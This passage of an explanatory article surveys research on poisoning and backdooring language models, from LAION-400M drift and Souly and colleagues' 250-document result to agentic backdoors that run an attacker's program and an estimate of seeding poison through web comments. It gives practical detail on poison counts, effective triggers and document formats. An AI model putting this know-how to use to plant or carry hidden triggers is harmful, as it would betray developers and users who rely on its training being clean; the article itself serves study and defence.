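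About 175 million images in LAION-400M had changed noticeably within roughly five months of its release. A check of a few thousand domains found nothing malicious. Ordinary website maintenance had therefore changed so much of the training data that a deliberate change to 1,000 images would be very hard to spot. As of 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

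Some Wikipedia vandalism presumably ends up in snapshots of the site by chance, but vandals usually target human readers, and the effect on trained models is unknown. Spammers are the clearest case of real attackers with a motive to fool a classifier. Barreno and colleagues observed in 2010 that spammers' known methods were mostly evasion, which corrupts training data only if the filter later learns from the messages.

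Even if poisoning were confirmed in a deployed system, the size of its effect would be uncertain, because the owner rarely has a clean copy of the data or a model trained on one to compare against.

### Why a count can matter more than a fraction

The 1,000 poisoned images that worked on LAION-400M would make up 1.7% of MNIST's training set, but they are only 0.00025% of LAION's 400 million images. The importance of this fraction depends on whether the clean data counteract the poison.

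In the number-line example, a fixed number of poisoned points has less effect as the dataset grows. Two poisoned points at 12 moved the boundary by 0.83 when the class had ten clean points. With 1,000 clean points, the same two would move it by only 0.01, and the attacker would need 200 to move it by 0.83. The effect in this example depends on the fraction of the class's training points that are poisoned.

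They do not oppose a change to a weight that only a trigger activates. In one pass through the data, with learning rate η and batch size B, m poisoned examples with gradients gⱼ change such a weight by

−(η/B) Σ gⱼ, with j running from 1 to m.

In this idealized case, the number of clean examples has no effect, so the relevant budget is the number of poisoned examples. Real networks only approximate this case. They have no weight reserved for the trigger, and many training methods shrink all weights slightly at each step, so a long run of clean data can weaken the response to the trigger.

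Schwarzschild and colleagues found that a fixed percentage of poisoned data is a poor guide to the success of targeted attacks and backdoors in general. When they kept the poisoned share at 1% and enlarged the training set from 500 images to 50,000, the success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%, while that of the clean-label backdoor rose from 6% to 92%.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

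The strongest evidence for measuring poison by count rather than by share of the data comes from language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text.

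Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls 0.1% of the tokens, which would have required about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

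Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned finished models, that is, trained them further on a smaller dataset. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

They were cautious about what this means for products, because producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and they did not test whether the backdoor persists through the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened during continued training on clean text.

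### How well the number holds up

Work from 2026 supports the idea that a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but not that the same number applies everywhere. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, using a backdoor meant to make it issue hidden calls to software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a narrower test than the one by Souly and colleagues.

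In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), far fewer examples were enough. The victims trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to an existing model.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the initial training data of models that were later trained on clean data to carry out tasks by typing computer commands. The backdoor was meant to make the model download and run an attacker's program, and it survived all three stages of clean training. The table compares the counts.

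| Experiment | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, training from scratch | 100 | Failed |
| Souly and colleagues, training from scratch | 250 | Gibberish after the trigger at every model size |
| *SilentCall*, fine-tuning | Below 750 | No run reached 90% success |
| *SilentCall*, fine-tuning | About 1,000 | Runs commonly reached 90% success |
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, 1.5 billion parameters | 23 | Reliable success |
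| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, 7 billion parameters | 15 or fewer | Reliable success |
| Hu and colleagues, training from scratch, then clean training | 2,500 | Harmful command on 1.4% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues, training from scratch, then clean training | About 500,000 | Harmful command on 20% of prompts |

The last two rows come from single training runs with a rare string of characters as the trigger. A prompt counts as a success if the model gave the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts, so the rate per attempt is lower. File paths containing the word "anthropic" worked much better as a trigger. With them, Hu and colleagues got the command on 92.7% of prompts using about 0.1% poison. Poison documents that described the rule in ordinary prose worked far better than sample conversations that demonstrated it, which reached only 3.2% with the same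 trigger.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of doing so by posting comments on web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. In simulations, 71.9% of inserted comments survived the conversion of a page to plain text, and about 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments passed the quality filters. The overall chance is

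0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

Placing 250 documents would therefore take about 190,000 attempts, which software could automate. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real sites, so the estimate doesn't account for moderators or spam filters. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues also found that this removes gibberish poison, but that about two thirds of false claims survive it.

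Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether larger models are more vulnerable after clean training. Hu and colleagues' backdoor grew stronger with size, working on 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters and 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues biased models towards one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The experiments used different models and training methods, and they also differed in how much the clean data counteracted the poison. Ordinary web text discusses Boeing and Airbus at length but doesn't cover how a model should respond to a secret trigger.
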